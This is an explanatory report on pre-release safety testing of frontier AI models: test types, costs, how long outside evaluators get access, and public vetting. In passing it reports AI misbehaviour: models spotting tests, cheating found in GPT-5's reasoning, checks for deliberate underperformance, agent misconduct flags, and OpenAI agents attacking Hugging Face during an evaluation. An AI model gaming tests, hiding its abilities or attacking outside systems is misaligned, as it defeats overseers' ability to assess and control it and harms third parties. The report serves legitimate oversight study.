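# Testing frontier AI models before release: what it costs, what it catches, and whether public vetting builds trust

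## What is tested before release, by whom, and why it is disputed

Pre-release stress testing is an attempt to find out what harm an AI model can do, and whether its safeguards hold, before its developer offers it to outside users. Safeguards are the refusals, filters, monitoring and access limits meant to prevent misuse of dangerous capabilities. The testing covers frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached so far, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers do most of the testing, and outside organisations and a few government institutes do some. People disagree about how much the tests find and whether companies act on the results.

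Deciding which models count as frontier is partly a matter of judgement. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024), the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) says it chose to test systems likely to match or beat the best existing ones. It took the computing power used in training as a rough guide, and acknowledged that this could miss other risky systems. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) that some developers also exempt models trained with little computing power, though not specialised ones such as those trained mainly on biological sequence data.

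A company's own staff usually use a model before anyone else does. Release begins when someone outside the company can use it, and it takes three forms: access for selected partners, general access through an app or a paid connection, and downloadable weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A developer can add filters to a model it runs on its own computers, or withdraw it, but it cannot recall weights that others have copied. The Frontier Model Forum points out that being able to change course helps with risks that build up gradually, but much less with sudden, severe harm.

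### The five kinds of test

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when testers push it to do its best. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, 322 questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong. The questions were written for SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. Each came with four to ten statements, and the model earned credit only if it picked all the true ones and no false ones. Astra scored 55.78%, compared with an average of 22.1% for 36 virologists.

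That result is good evidence that Astra can answer hard questions about virology, but much weaker evidence that a novice could use it to grow a virus. A low score would have proved even less, because better prompts, more tools or longer runs might have raised it, and OpenAI calls its results "a lower bound on potential capabilities". High scores can also mislead. Astra got full marks on a test of breaking into the software that runs web code in Chrome, but OpenAI thinks the score may be inflated because, in one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different published flaw, and got in through that.

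In red-teaming, people or programs act as adversaries and search for a model's failures. The AI Security Institute described two approaches. Experts either probe whether the model will help with the known steps of, for example, a particular crime, or they start from a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, and see how far the model gets. Red-teaming can find failures that nobody had written a test question for. But it takes a lot of expert time, so it covers fewer areas than automated tests do, and testers usually try each scenario only once. Finding no failures is therefore weak evidence that the model has none.

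Safeguard testing checks whether attackers can get past a model's protections. OpenAI used both a fixed set of hostile prompts and automated attackers that adapt to the model's replies over several turns. When the adaptive attackers get *n* attempts, the model passes only if it withstands all of them. This is the right way to count, because an attacker needs just one success. If a safeguard stops 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that it stops a hundred in a row is 0.99^100, or about 37%. No such test covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. Refusal rates on single prompts also may not show how a model behaves as a conversation develops, according to a November 2026 Anthropic paper covered in Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

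Human trials, or uplift studies, measure how much a model helps a person. Researchers give one group of novices the model and a comparison group only ordinary resources such as internet search, set both the same task, and compare how often they succeed. The Frontier Model Forum considers realistic simulations of this sort the most direct measure of risk widely available, and quizzes that test only knowledge are a poor substitute. Trials can overstate the risk because the organisers give participants a laboratory, materials and a clear goal, all of which a real attacker would have to find alone. They can also understate it, because a small trial can miss a real effect in the statistical noise. Because the trials are so expensive, the Forum suggests running them periodically to gauge the general level of risk, rather than once per model.

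Some tests check whether a model acting on its own stays within its permissions, deceives its users or sabotages work. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misconduct as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That result does not guarantee improvement on unfamiliar tasks, and models can sometimes tell that they are in a test. OpenAI also uses AI agents to look for misconduct. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* reports that the company acknowledges that what the agents find depends on their methods and access, and does not show how often the problem occurs in ordinary use.

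### From checkpoint to system card

Testing starts with a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from some point in its training. Ideally testers get the exact version that the developer will release, but often they get a closely related one. The Frontier Model Forum warns that methods for confirming that nothing important changed between the two versions are not yet reliable.

Internal tests come next. Automated tests are quick, and a surprising result leads to slower work by experts. OpenAI also required Astra to pass an evaluation of its conduct before staff could use it, then restricted its use for a period before making it more widely available inside the company as a coding agent.

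The developer then compares the results with its thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability, set in advance, at which it has said it will add safeguards or withhold a model. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, found capability thresholds in nine of twelve published company policies. OpenAI's policy has two levels. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. Astra reached Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, but stayed below High for AI self-improvement.

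This comparison involves some judgment. On one of the biology tests, Astra scored 63.33%, below OpenAI's mark of 80%, but it had refused many of the questions. Counting every refusal as a correct answer raised its score to 90%, above the mark. Astra exceeded the marks on two other tests without this adjustment. OpenAI says it had difficulty setting the marks for three new tests of the Critical level in biology, and it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

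Outside testers get access around this time, for periods that vary considerably and are often short. SecureBio tested Astra's biological capabilities, and Irregular, a security company, tested its hacking ability. UK AISI examined whether the model has capabilities that could help it evade monitoring.

Developers choose safeguards based on test findings, so a result can change the terms of a release without stopping it. OpenAI added monitoring for misconduct to all outside use in which Astra operates tools, and trained the model to refuse more when a user looks high-risk. Anthropic's handling of Claude Sonnet 5.5, a less dramatic case, is probably more typical. The company treated the model as having "CB-1" capabilities, a category in its policy on chemical and biological risk, and says it released the model with the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as an earlier model,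 Claude Opus 5.

The Frontier Model Forum reports that, after testing, designated decision-makers typically have the power to stop a release and must formally accept any remaining risk. Many developers keep these decision-makers separate from the people who ran the tests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve written policies against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The commitments were often too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do or to check afterwards whether it had kept its word. The scores cover only the documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its policy.

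The last step is the system card, the developer's published report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI published Astra's on the day of release, September 3, and revised it on three later dates that month, once to correct health scores from a misconfigured test.

### Who does the testing

Developers have the model, the computing power and the people who know how to get the most out of the model. But they are not independent of their own product, and they sometimes lack specialist knowledge. OpenAI, for example, did not write the virology questions itself.

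Independent evaluators can supply both, but only if a developer gives them access. According to METR's *Featured Research* page, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens, the units in which developers meter use of a model. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a broader arrangement from November 2026, under which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire can see unfinished models, source code and training data, as each assessment requires. An evaluator that relies on a company for access has a reason to stay on good terms with it. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about the field's independence as well as its science.

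Government bodies bring knowledge that the others cannot easily get, especially secret information about who might attack and how. Most cannot compel developers to cooperate, so, like private evaluators, they depend on developers' consent. A speaker in a Lawfare discussion counted ten government-backed AI safety institutes or similar offices, of which only the EU AI Office was a regulator. The AI Security Institute asked for a version of the model without trained refusals, the ability to switch off other safeguards, and regular talks with the developer's engineers. Developers and private evaluators in turn depend on governments for threat information and for any rule requiring developers to give access. The American scheme for testing hacking ability is voluntary (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*).

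### What "public vetting" can mean

"Public vetting" can mean that a developer publishes its test results, lets independent bodies test the model, or lets anyone use the model and report what goes wrong. If the developer only publishes its own results, the public has to rely on the developer's account of its own product. Independent testing doesn't inform the public either if nothing about it is published. In the strict sense, public vetting requires both testers who are independent of the developer and methods, results or verdicts that the public can see.

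A limited release to partners is not by itself independent testing, public vetting or a public trial. A bank with early access is a customer, with no particular duty to look for dangers or tell anyone about them. If the partners include independent bodies that set out to test the model, the release counts as independent testing, and it becomes public vetting once their findings are public. It cannot be a public trial because the public has no access to the model.

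There is sometimes a good reason to limit who can test a model, because a public trial of a tool for breaking into computers would give the tool to the people the safeguards are meant to stop. Before Astra's launch, OpenAI announced that it would first give only a group of testers access to the advanced cybersecurity functions, and would later widen access for defensive work.

### The argument that testing repays its cost

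Testing is meant to build trust as well as prevent harm. OpenAI says it invites outside experts partly to foster trust, and the AI Security Institute expects independent testing to support public confidence. The combined argument has five premises, and each could be false.

1. Tests find dangers. This fails if the harms that follow releases come mostly from things the tests missed.
2. Findings change decisions. This fails if developers would release the same models, with the same safeguards and on the same dates, whatever the tests found.
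3. The cost and the delay are bearable. This fails if the money and lost time exceed the benefits, or if careful developers merely lose their customers to careless ones.
4. Visible vetting raises warranted trust, meaning reliance that a system's actual properties justify. This fails if people who see the vetting trust the model no more than before, or trust a badly tested model just as much as a well tested one.
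5. Trust speeds adoption. This fails if people and firms take up AI at the same pace whether they trust it or not.

The premises do not all carry the same weight. Let *p* be the chance that tests find a serious danger, *q* the chance that the finding leads the developer to prevent the harm, and *H* the size of that harm. Let *A* be the gain from faster adoption, *C* the cost of the tests and *D* the loss from delay. Testing repays its cost when

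*p* × *q* × *H* + *A* > *C* + *D*.

If vetting doesn't increase trust, or trust doesn't increase adoption, *A* is zero, but the argument can still succeed on prevented harm alone. Preventing harm requires both finding dangers and acting on them, so if either *p* or *q* is zero, no harm is prevented. Passing the tests was never meant to prove a model safe, and in 2024 the AI Security Institute judged that the science was too young for independent evaluation to work as certification.

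Some evaluators object that a test just before release, even one that works as intended, may come too late. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Evaluators who share this view want outside testing during training. Anthropic has likewise said, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, that keeping a model internal does not automatically make it safe. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a legal minimum wait before a company may use a new model internally for anything except safety tests, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90.

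## What testing costs in money

No frontier developer has published what it spends on testing a model before release, so anyone estimating *C*, the cost of the tests, has to add up its parts. Someone has to write the test tasks, and the model uses computing power each time it attempts one. Human experts mark answers, or take the same test to provide a score for comparison. Tests of dangerous skills need secure facilities, so that a model attempting to hack a test system cannot reach real ones. Staff run the tests and interpret the results, and the developer then has to fix the problems found.

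People who argue that testing repays its cost count the harm that fixes prevent as a benefit, so they have to count the price of the fixes too. This holds even though fixing a flaw is arguably not a cost of testing, since the flaw was there whether or not anyone looked for it.

### The cost of one round of tests

For one model, a round of tests costs

*N* × *k* × *c* + *h* × *w* + *B*

where *N* is the number of tasks, *k* the number of attempts at each, *c* the average computing cost of an attempt, *h* the hours of human work, *w* the cost of an hour, and *B* the cost of building the tasks. The formula leaves out secure facilities and repairs. A tester pays *B* once and can spread it over every model that takes the test, for as long as the tasks stay useful. The other costs come back with each new model.

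Few testers publish the figures needed for this calculation. The clearest example is FrontierMath Erdős, a set of unsolved mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. It does not test for danger and is used here only because its prices are public. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom asked five models to prove or disprove 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed or popularised. The models had to write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. Each model got one attempt per problem and could spend at most $300 on it. So *N* is 68, *k* is 1 and *c* is at most $300, and one pass costs at most $20,400 per model, or $102,000 for all five.

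The real bill for GPT-6 Astra was higher. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the software that enforced the spending limit used GPT-5.6 Sol's, which turned out to be about half as high. Attempts that stopped at an apparent $300 had really cost $545 to $572. All but three of the 68 attempts stopped there, so the pass must have cost roughly $36,000 to $38,000. Any outside tester who gets a model before its prices are public could make the same mistake.

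Most of the money went on failed attempts. Astra solved two problems within the limit, for $218 and $247, while its unsuccessful attempts ran until the budget was gone. The other four models used their whole budget without solving any problems. A danger test that stops when the model succeeds will likewise cost the most when the model can't do the dangerous thing.

Epoch then spent much more on Astra, with larger budgets and varying set-ups. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that all attempts together cost over $220,000 and brought the number of solved problems to five. Astra completed 172 attempts at 56 of the other problems and solved none.

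Two of the five solutions were found in only one of three attempts. If the true success rate is one in three, a tester would need eight attempts to bring the chance of missing the ability below 5%, since (2/3)^8 is about 4%. Eight passes over the whole set would cost up to $163,200. The $300 limit would also have to rise, because those two solutions cost $363 and $617.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by October 29, many of them in a single release of proofs from OpenAI. Astra's score of 3% accurately reflected what it did for $300 a problem, but was a poor predictor of how many problems would be solved within two months.

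### When tasks and people cost more than computing

The Erdős set was cheap to build because 50 of its 68 formal statements came from a public library maintained by Google DeepMind, and cheap to grade because a program checked the proofs. Tests of dangerous skills often have no such library to draw on and no program that can check the answers.

Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, he said, EquiStamp would need to buy information about such flaws. Each can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the Russian and North Korean governments bid against other buyers. A set of 68, the size of Epoch's, would cost $3.4 million to $6.8 million before any model was tested. The benchmark would also become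 less useful as software makers learned of the flaws and repaired them. One frontier company told Canal that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead. That would save the purchase price, but the model would be tested on software that other people depend on.

Human work is the other large expense. Epoch AI says paying mathematicians is its main cost for a separate collection of unsolved problems, each with its own checking program. Where no program can check the answers, people have to. Adamczewski and Bloom describe First Proof, a project in which 30 expert referees reviewed 39 AI-written solutions, with two or three referees on each. The organisers would have to repeat that work for every new system.

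The cost of human baselines, the scores that people get on the same test, is seldom public. Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — FrontierMath Benchmark Improvements* (2025) records a $70,000 grant for a tournament to measure human mathematicians on part of an earlier FrontierMath set, and for some further testing. That is more than three times the maximum cost of a pass over the Erdős problems, though a baseline can be used for many models.

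Uplift trials with human novices are likely to cost even more, but no frontier developer has published the price of one. As a rough illustration with invented figures, paying 100 novices $30 an hour for 40 hours each in a laboratory would cost $120,000, before rent, materials or supervision.

### What cyber tests cost to run

Hacking tests have the best public price data of any tests for dangerous capabilities. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, UK AISI and the security company Irregular gave models much larger budgets than testers normally do. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* adds prices for a cyber range, a simulated company network that the model must take over in 32 steps.

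| Test | Limit per attempt | Computing cost per attempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UK AISI's separate hacking tasks | 50 million tokens | about $10 on average, under $60 at most |
| Irregular's hacking tasks | 1,000 turns | under $1 for easy tasks, up to $20 for most others, near $100 for a few |
| Cyber range, Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | 100 million tokens | about $85 |
| Cyber range, GLM-5.2 | 100 million tokens | about $46 |
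| Cyber range, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 100 million tokens | $1.19 |

The prices for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which have downloadable weights, are estimates from the developers' price lists. UK AISI used other providers, so it may have paid different prices.

At these prices, the computing for a fairly thorough cyber test of a model like Opus 4.6 comes to a rough total of less than $6,000. UK AISI's full set has 96 tasks, and AISI averaged five runs of up to 50 million tokens on the harder ones when it tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026. Five attempts at each of the 96 tasks, at $10 an attempt, would cost $4,800. Ten runs on the range, the usual number in the open-weight comparison, would add $850.

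Stronger models cost more. Crosley points out in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* that Mythos Preview's list price per token is five times that of Opus, which would put a range run at a few hundred dollars. He also notes that UK AISI has published no price for a run that completed the range. If Mythos Preview uses about as many tokens, the $5,650 cost would rise fivefold but stay under $30,000. That excludes the costs of designing and building the range and employing people who can tell whether a result is real, which are probably much larger.

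The computing bill can also grow quickly if testers want to find the most a model can do. UK AISI found that success rates rise roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points. About 8% of its tasks were solved only after it raised the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million. As an illustration, it describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of 25 percentage points for a 25-fold increase in budget. If the pattern held, the next 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens, and an attempt that cost $10 at 50 million tokens would cost about $250.

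Larger budgets may not keep improving performance outside cyber tests. UK AISI cites METR results suggesting that they stop helping on some software engineering tasks. In cyber tests, though, a model tested on a small budget can appear safely below a threshold that it would cross with a larger one.

Irregular suggests choosing a budget by tracking the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. With a tiny budget almost nothing succeeds, so the figure is very high. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when extra money only prolongs attempts that have already gone wrong. The figure also estimates what the same attack would cost a criminal with the same model. A tester who stops at $10 an attempt learns little about what an attacker willing to spend $1,000 could do.

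### Frontier models cost more to test each year

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measured what it costs to run models on three standard tests of science, mathematics and programming. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of running the best available model rose roughly 3- to 18-fold a year, while the price of reaching any fixed score fell 5- to 10-fold a year.

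Testing can get more expensive even as the price per token falls, because newer models use far more tokens. If tokens become ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as many, the bill goes up tenfold. Looking for new dangers gets more expensive because it requires testing the strongest model, while checking whether a cheap model has reached last year's level of danger gets cheaper.

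The rising trend is too imprecise to budget with. It rests on a handful of record-setting models per test, and the average cost of running one of the three tests, SWE-bench Verified, stayed roughly flat even though some models cost thousands of dollars to test. If a $20,400 test followed the trend for two years, it would cost between about $184,000 and $6.6 million. Testers can keep their spending limit where it is, as Epoch does, but then the test measures a smaller share of what each new model can do.

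### Security, monitoring and repairs

OpenAI had to rebuild much of its testing environment in the summer of 2026, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that tighter security brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no dollar figure. Automated systems now monitor training runs and tests in which models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, and all of Astra's tool use. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the work it covers.

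OpenAI's new safety monitoring adds 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitors, not to the cost of everything OpenAI runs. On a test that uses $20,400 of computing, it would add about $4,100. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company will not bill customers for it. Much of the expense is for monitoring training and everyday internal use, which would be needed even without testing.

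When a lab restricts a model, other models can use the hardware this frees. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that the computing assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the week after OpenAI moved Astra into more secure environments in August. Other models used about 85% of the freed computing. The main loss was therefore the difference in value between the Astra work and the work that replaced it, which outsiders cannot put a price on.

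In September 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI had shifted 5 to 10 percent of its computing to safety work. OpenAI's August post does not include that figure. Thezvi quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that month that the company had moved "a lot of compute" to alignment research and monitoring. Alignment research is work on making models behave as intended, and most of it is not testing, so even an accurate figure of 5 to 10 percent would overstate the cost of pre-release tests. Announced shares also call for caution, because Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI never fulfilled an earlier commitment to devote 20 percent of its computing to a safety team. The team's co-leader said on resigning that it had sometimes struggled to get computing.

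### How large the bill is beside everything else

Governments do publish what they spend. The US testing centre CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which implies a British budget of around $80 million. CAISSI's entire budget would buy 100 to 200 unpublished software flaws at Canal's prices, or about 490 passes over the Erdős problems. How much testing a public body can afford therefore depends heavily on which dangers it looks for.

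For the largest developers these sums are small. eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* cites reported plans for OpenAI to spend about $750 billion on computing through 2030, both to train models and to run them for customers. Spread evenly over five years, that is $150 billion a year. The whole British testing budget is about 0.05% of that annual figure, and if OpenAI spent ten times that budget on its own tests, the share would be about 0.5%.

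The direct price of testing is therefore very unlikely to make it unaffordable for a company of this size. Large costs could come from hardening the test environments, fixing the problems the tests find, and taking computing and skilled staff away from other work, but no amounts have been published for these. System cards give detailed scores but not the cost of the tests. Gundlach and colleagues ask evaluators to publish the price of their tests, and UK AISI asks them to publish their token and spending limits, which would at least let outsiders estimate the cost of the computing.

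### Whether the cost favours the largest firms

Critics of mandatory testing often object that big companies can absorb the expense and small ones can't. Fixed costs support this objection because they take up a larger share of a small company's revenue. A set of software flaws that costs $5 million would take 10% of annual revenue at a company that brings in $50 million a year, and 0.01% at one that brings in $50 billion.

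Computing costs depend on the price of the model, so a cyber range run that costs $85 with Opus costs $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Monitoring costs are a percentage rather than a fixed sum. The cost of building tests is fixed, but several developers can share it, and a public institute that has built a cyber range can run any number of companies' models on it. A rule that made each developer build its own tests and run its own human trials would hit small developers hardest.

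Legislators can also exempt small developers. California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, reserved its fuller duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. At that threshold, a $5 million testing bill is 1% of revenue. But a developer's revenue doesn't measure how dangerous its models are. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well on its cyber tests as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier, and anyone can download such a model and build on it, including a firm with hardly any revenue. The institute could test GLM-5.2 for about $46 a range run, at no cost to the developer, but the model's weights were already public by then.

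Rising prices may concentrate model testing among fewer organizations more than they concentrate model development. Gundlach and colleagues say that these prices strain small academic groups, especially when a study needs several models or benchmarks, and that costly benchmarking has helped private firms such as Artificial Analysis grow. Those firms can afford to test many models, but they share only some of their results and keep other data, including past prices, hidden or hard to get.

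## How long outside testers get, and what they can do in that time

Developers usually give outside evaluators access to a model shortly before its release. The access window, the time an evaluator has with the model before release, has ranged from three working days to about four weeks in the cases disclosed since 2025.

The figures are scattered across system cards and evaluators' reports. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists them with quotes from the original documents. miclchen compiled the list with the help of an AI model, then spot-checked and corrected it. These are the main entries from 2025 onwards.

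| Model and release | Outside tester | Disclosed window |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, on an earlier checkpoint |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI's system card) or three weeks (METR's report) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Access four weeks before release, three weeks of work |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | Access 7 days before release, on an early snapshot |
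| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISSI, then called CAISI | One week, with at least 2–3 days of red-teaming |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISSI, then called CAISI | One week |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days, on two checkpoints |

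For many models, nobody has published how long outside testing lasted, and those periods may have been longer or shorter than the published ones. METR (2026), for example, lists the kinds of access it had to GPT-5.6 Sol that June, but not how long the access lasted.

Testers told Axios in July 2026 that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. The disclosed figures neither confirm nor refute this, because they come from different evaluators doing different work. Short windows are not new. METR had six days with o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024. The longer periods disclosed for two earlier OpenAI models cover whole testing programmes, and OpenAI did not say how long each tester had access. It began recruiting experts to probe GPT-4 about seven months before the model's release in March 2023, and red-teamers worked on GPT-4o for about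 two and a half months before its release in May 2024.

### The GPT-5 timeline

Among recent models, GPT-5 had the longest well-documented window for outside testing. METR received its first checkpoint on July 10, 2025, and gave OpenAI preliminary results on August 1. OpenAI released the model on August 7. There were 20 weekdays from first access to the day before release, and METR had used 17 of them when it gave its preliminary results. Public documents do not show whether it could still use the model after that.

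OpenAI then had three full working days between the preliminary results and the release. That is enough time to adjust a filter or add a warning to the system card, but probably not to retrain a model and test it again. After a serious finding on August 1, OpenAI would have had to either postpone the release or go ahead with the problem unsolved. An access window therefore has to leave time for the evaluator to test and the developer to respond.

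### The standard of 20 business days

Two documents give a figure for how long evaluators need. One is the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary set of commitments that developers can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, published by the European Commission in July 2025, commits developers to giving evaluation teams enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. It gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of a period that suits most serious risks and most testing methods. The time should also depend on how new the method is.

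Signatories must give this time to both their own evaluation teams and independent external ones. They can go without external evaluators if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed, which generally means that it scores no higher on relevant tests and has no known changes that would materially raise the risk. They can also do so if they searched early and found no qualified evaluators, but they must then take the added uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

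The other document, a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum called AEF-1, says that 20 business days or more are "often necessary" for substantially novel systems, so an evaluator can work faster and still follow it. SecureBio, which says it follows the standard, tested GPT-5.5 in eight days, six of them weekdays.

Neither text sets a strict minimum. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) says at one point that the Code requires 20 business days for most evaluations, but the Code's own wording is weaker. UK AISI had three working days with Opus 4.6, which is 15% of the period the Code describes as appropriate for most tests. This does not prove that Anthropic broke a commitment.

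### Why days on a calendar overstate the testing

Evaluators rarely get full use of the days they have. Researchers told Axios that they often share a single connection to the model with other testers, which limits how much each can use. METR's test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had 170 tasks and allowed up to 32 million tokens per attempt, so one attempt at each task could use up to 5.44 billion tokens. If a shared connection limited METR to a million tokens a minute (an invented figure), that could take almost four days of continuous running. METR also reports that the connection it used lacked a setting for requesting several replies at once, which made its software use more tokens on each action.

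The model may also change during testing. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and similar behaviour, received one checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026 and another on January 26. A tester who gets a new version has to decide whether to repeat the first tests or assume the old results still hold. Testing an early checkpoint allows more time, but that checkpoint may differ from the model customers get. Waiting for the final version avoids this problem but leaves little time for testing.

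Safeguards can hide what a model can do. If a model refuses a question about a pathogen, the tester can't tell whether it could have answered, and may have to spend days trying to get past the refusals. Testers avoid that work if they have a version without trained refusals. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR both the final checkpoint and what METR calls a "railfree" version.

OpenAI also let METR read that model's raw chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. An automated review of GPT-5's reasoning had already exposed many cases of cheating and helped METR judge that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). METR would have found both much harder to establish from final answers alone.

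Although METR could see the model's reasoning when it assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it relied on OpenAI's statements that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities and that OpenAI knew of no evidence contradicting METR's main results. METR did not verify these statements, and another week with the same access would not have let it do so.

### Why Apollo gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6

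Apollo had at most 12 days between its first checkpoint and the release of Opus 4.6 on February 5, and it has indicated that it tested for less time than that. It concluded that the experiments it needed would take significant time to develop, and decided not to provide a formal assessment at that stage. Anthropic recorded the decision in the system card and released the model.

Apollo's assessment of Opus 4.6 is the clearest disclosed case of an evaluator lacking time for the tests it thought necessary. It is not evidence that the model was dangerous, or that a longer assessment would have found anything. Apollo had already measured low rates of deception in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and raised the concern that a model may behave well because it recognises a test. Designing a test that a model won't recognise takes longer than running an old test on a new model.

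Apollo's refusal was arguably more informative than a hurried report would have been. A reader who sees a few reassuring results from a known evaluator may not notice how little the evaluator had time to examine. But Apollo could not delay the release by refusing.

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues propose a common vocabulary for terms like "external testing", which can now mean anything from a few days of questions to a full inspection. They define three access levels, based on how much access to the model, information about it, and time testers get.

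| Level | What testers can do with the model | What the developer tells them | Time | Suggested use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AL1 | Query it, read its reasoning, try several checkpoints, use a version without trained refusals, switch filters off | Outline of training data, system prompt, statements about internal results, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
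| AL2 | Also train it further on their own data, control how it picks words, see the probabilities behind its answers | Also detailed test methods and run-time settings | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in capability |
| AL3 | Also inspect and alter its internal states | Also full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of training data | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the results |

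Access to a model's output probabilities can save testers a lot of time. Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in a thousand tries. A tester who can only ask questions needs about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, since 0.999^3,000 is about 5%. If the answer is short and the tester knows what to look for, the probabilities can reveal it in a few queries. Testers who can train the model further can remove its refusals, which gives them a better idea of the most it could do for someone else who removed them.

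Most of the testing windows disclosed since 2025 are too short even for AL1. GPT-5's just reaches 20 business days if every weekday before release counts. Charnock and colleagues found no company that had given outside evaluators more than 20 business days, and no outside evaluator that had tried full internal access on a closed model. They think AL2 is "clearly within reach". Their survey covers only what was public by January 2026, and OpenAI's November 2026 agreement with four evaluators may go further in some respects.

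European regulators may get deeper access than private evaluators. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI rules, welcomed draft rules under which the European Commission could examine model weights, hosting infrastructure and anything else a developer's staff can reach. The institute argues that some serious risks do not show up when testers can only send the model questions.

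### Why developers limit access

Developers have good reasons to be cautious about giving outside testers more access. With enough access to a model's internals, an outsider might reconstruct parts of it or even steal the weights. The probabilities a model assigns to its possible outputs can reveal its size and structure. A version that doesn't refuse harmful requests is dangerous if a tester misuses it or loses control of it. A record of successful attacks on the safeguards would help real attackers. Evaluators also work for several competing companies and could accidentally pass know-how between them.

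Most of these risks have partial remedies. Tlaie and Farrell, in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025), recommend controlled access to model internals, with layered defences against insiders and cyberattacks. The January 2026 paper, which Tlaie co-wrote, suggests keeping the weights on the developer's servers, giving testers accounts that expire, and logging everything they do. The developer's staff have to set this up and supervise it, often while also preparing a release.

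Confidentiality agreements give the developer some control over what the evaluator publishes. OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on non-public information. Sato, writing for METR, lists the cuts to its GPT-5 report, including longer extracts from the model's reasoning and details of OpenAI's assurances. SecureBio's rules let it withhold hazardous information and protected intellectual property, but forbid developers to cut results for looking bad.

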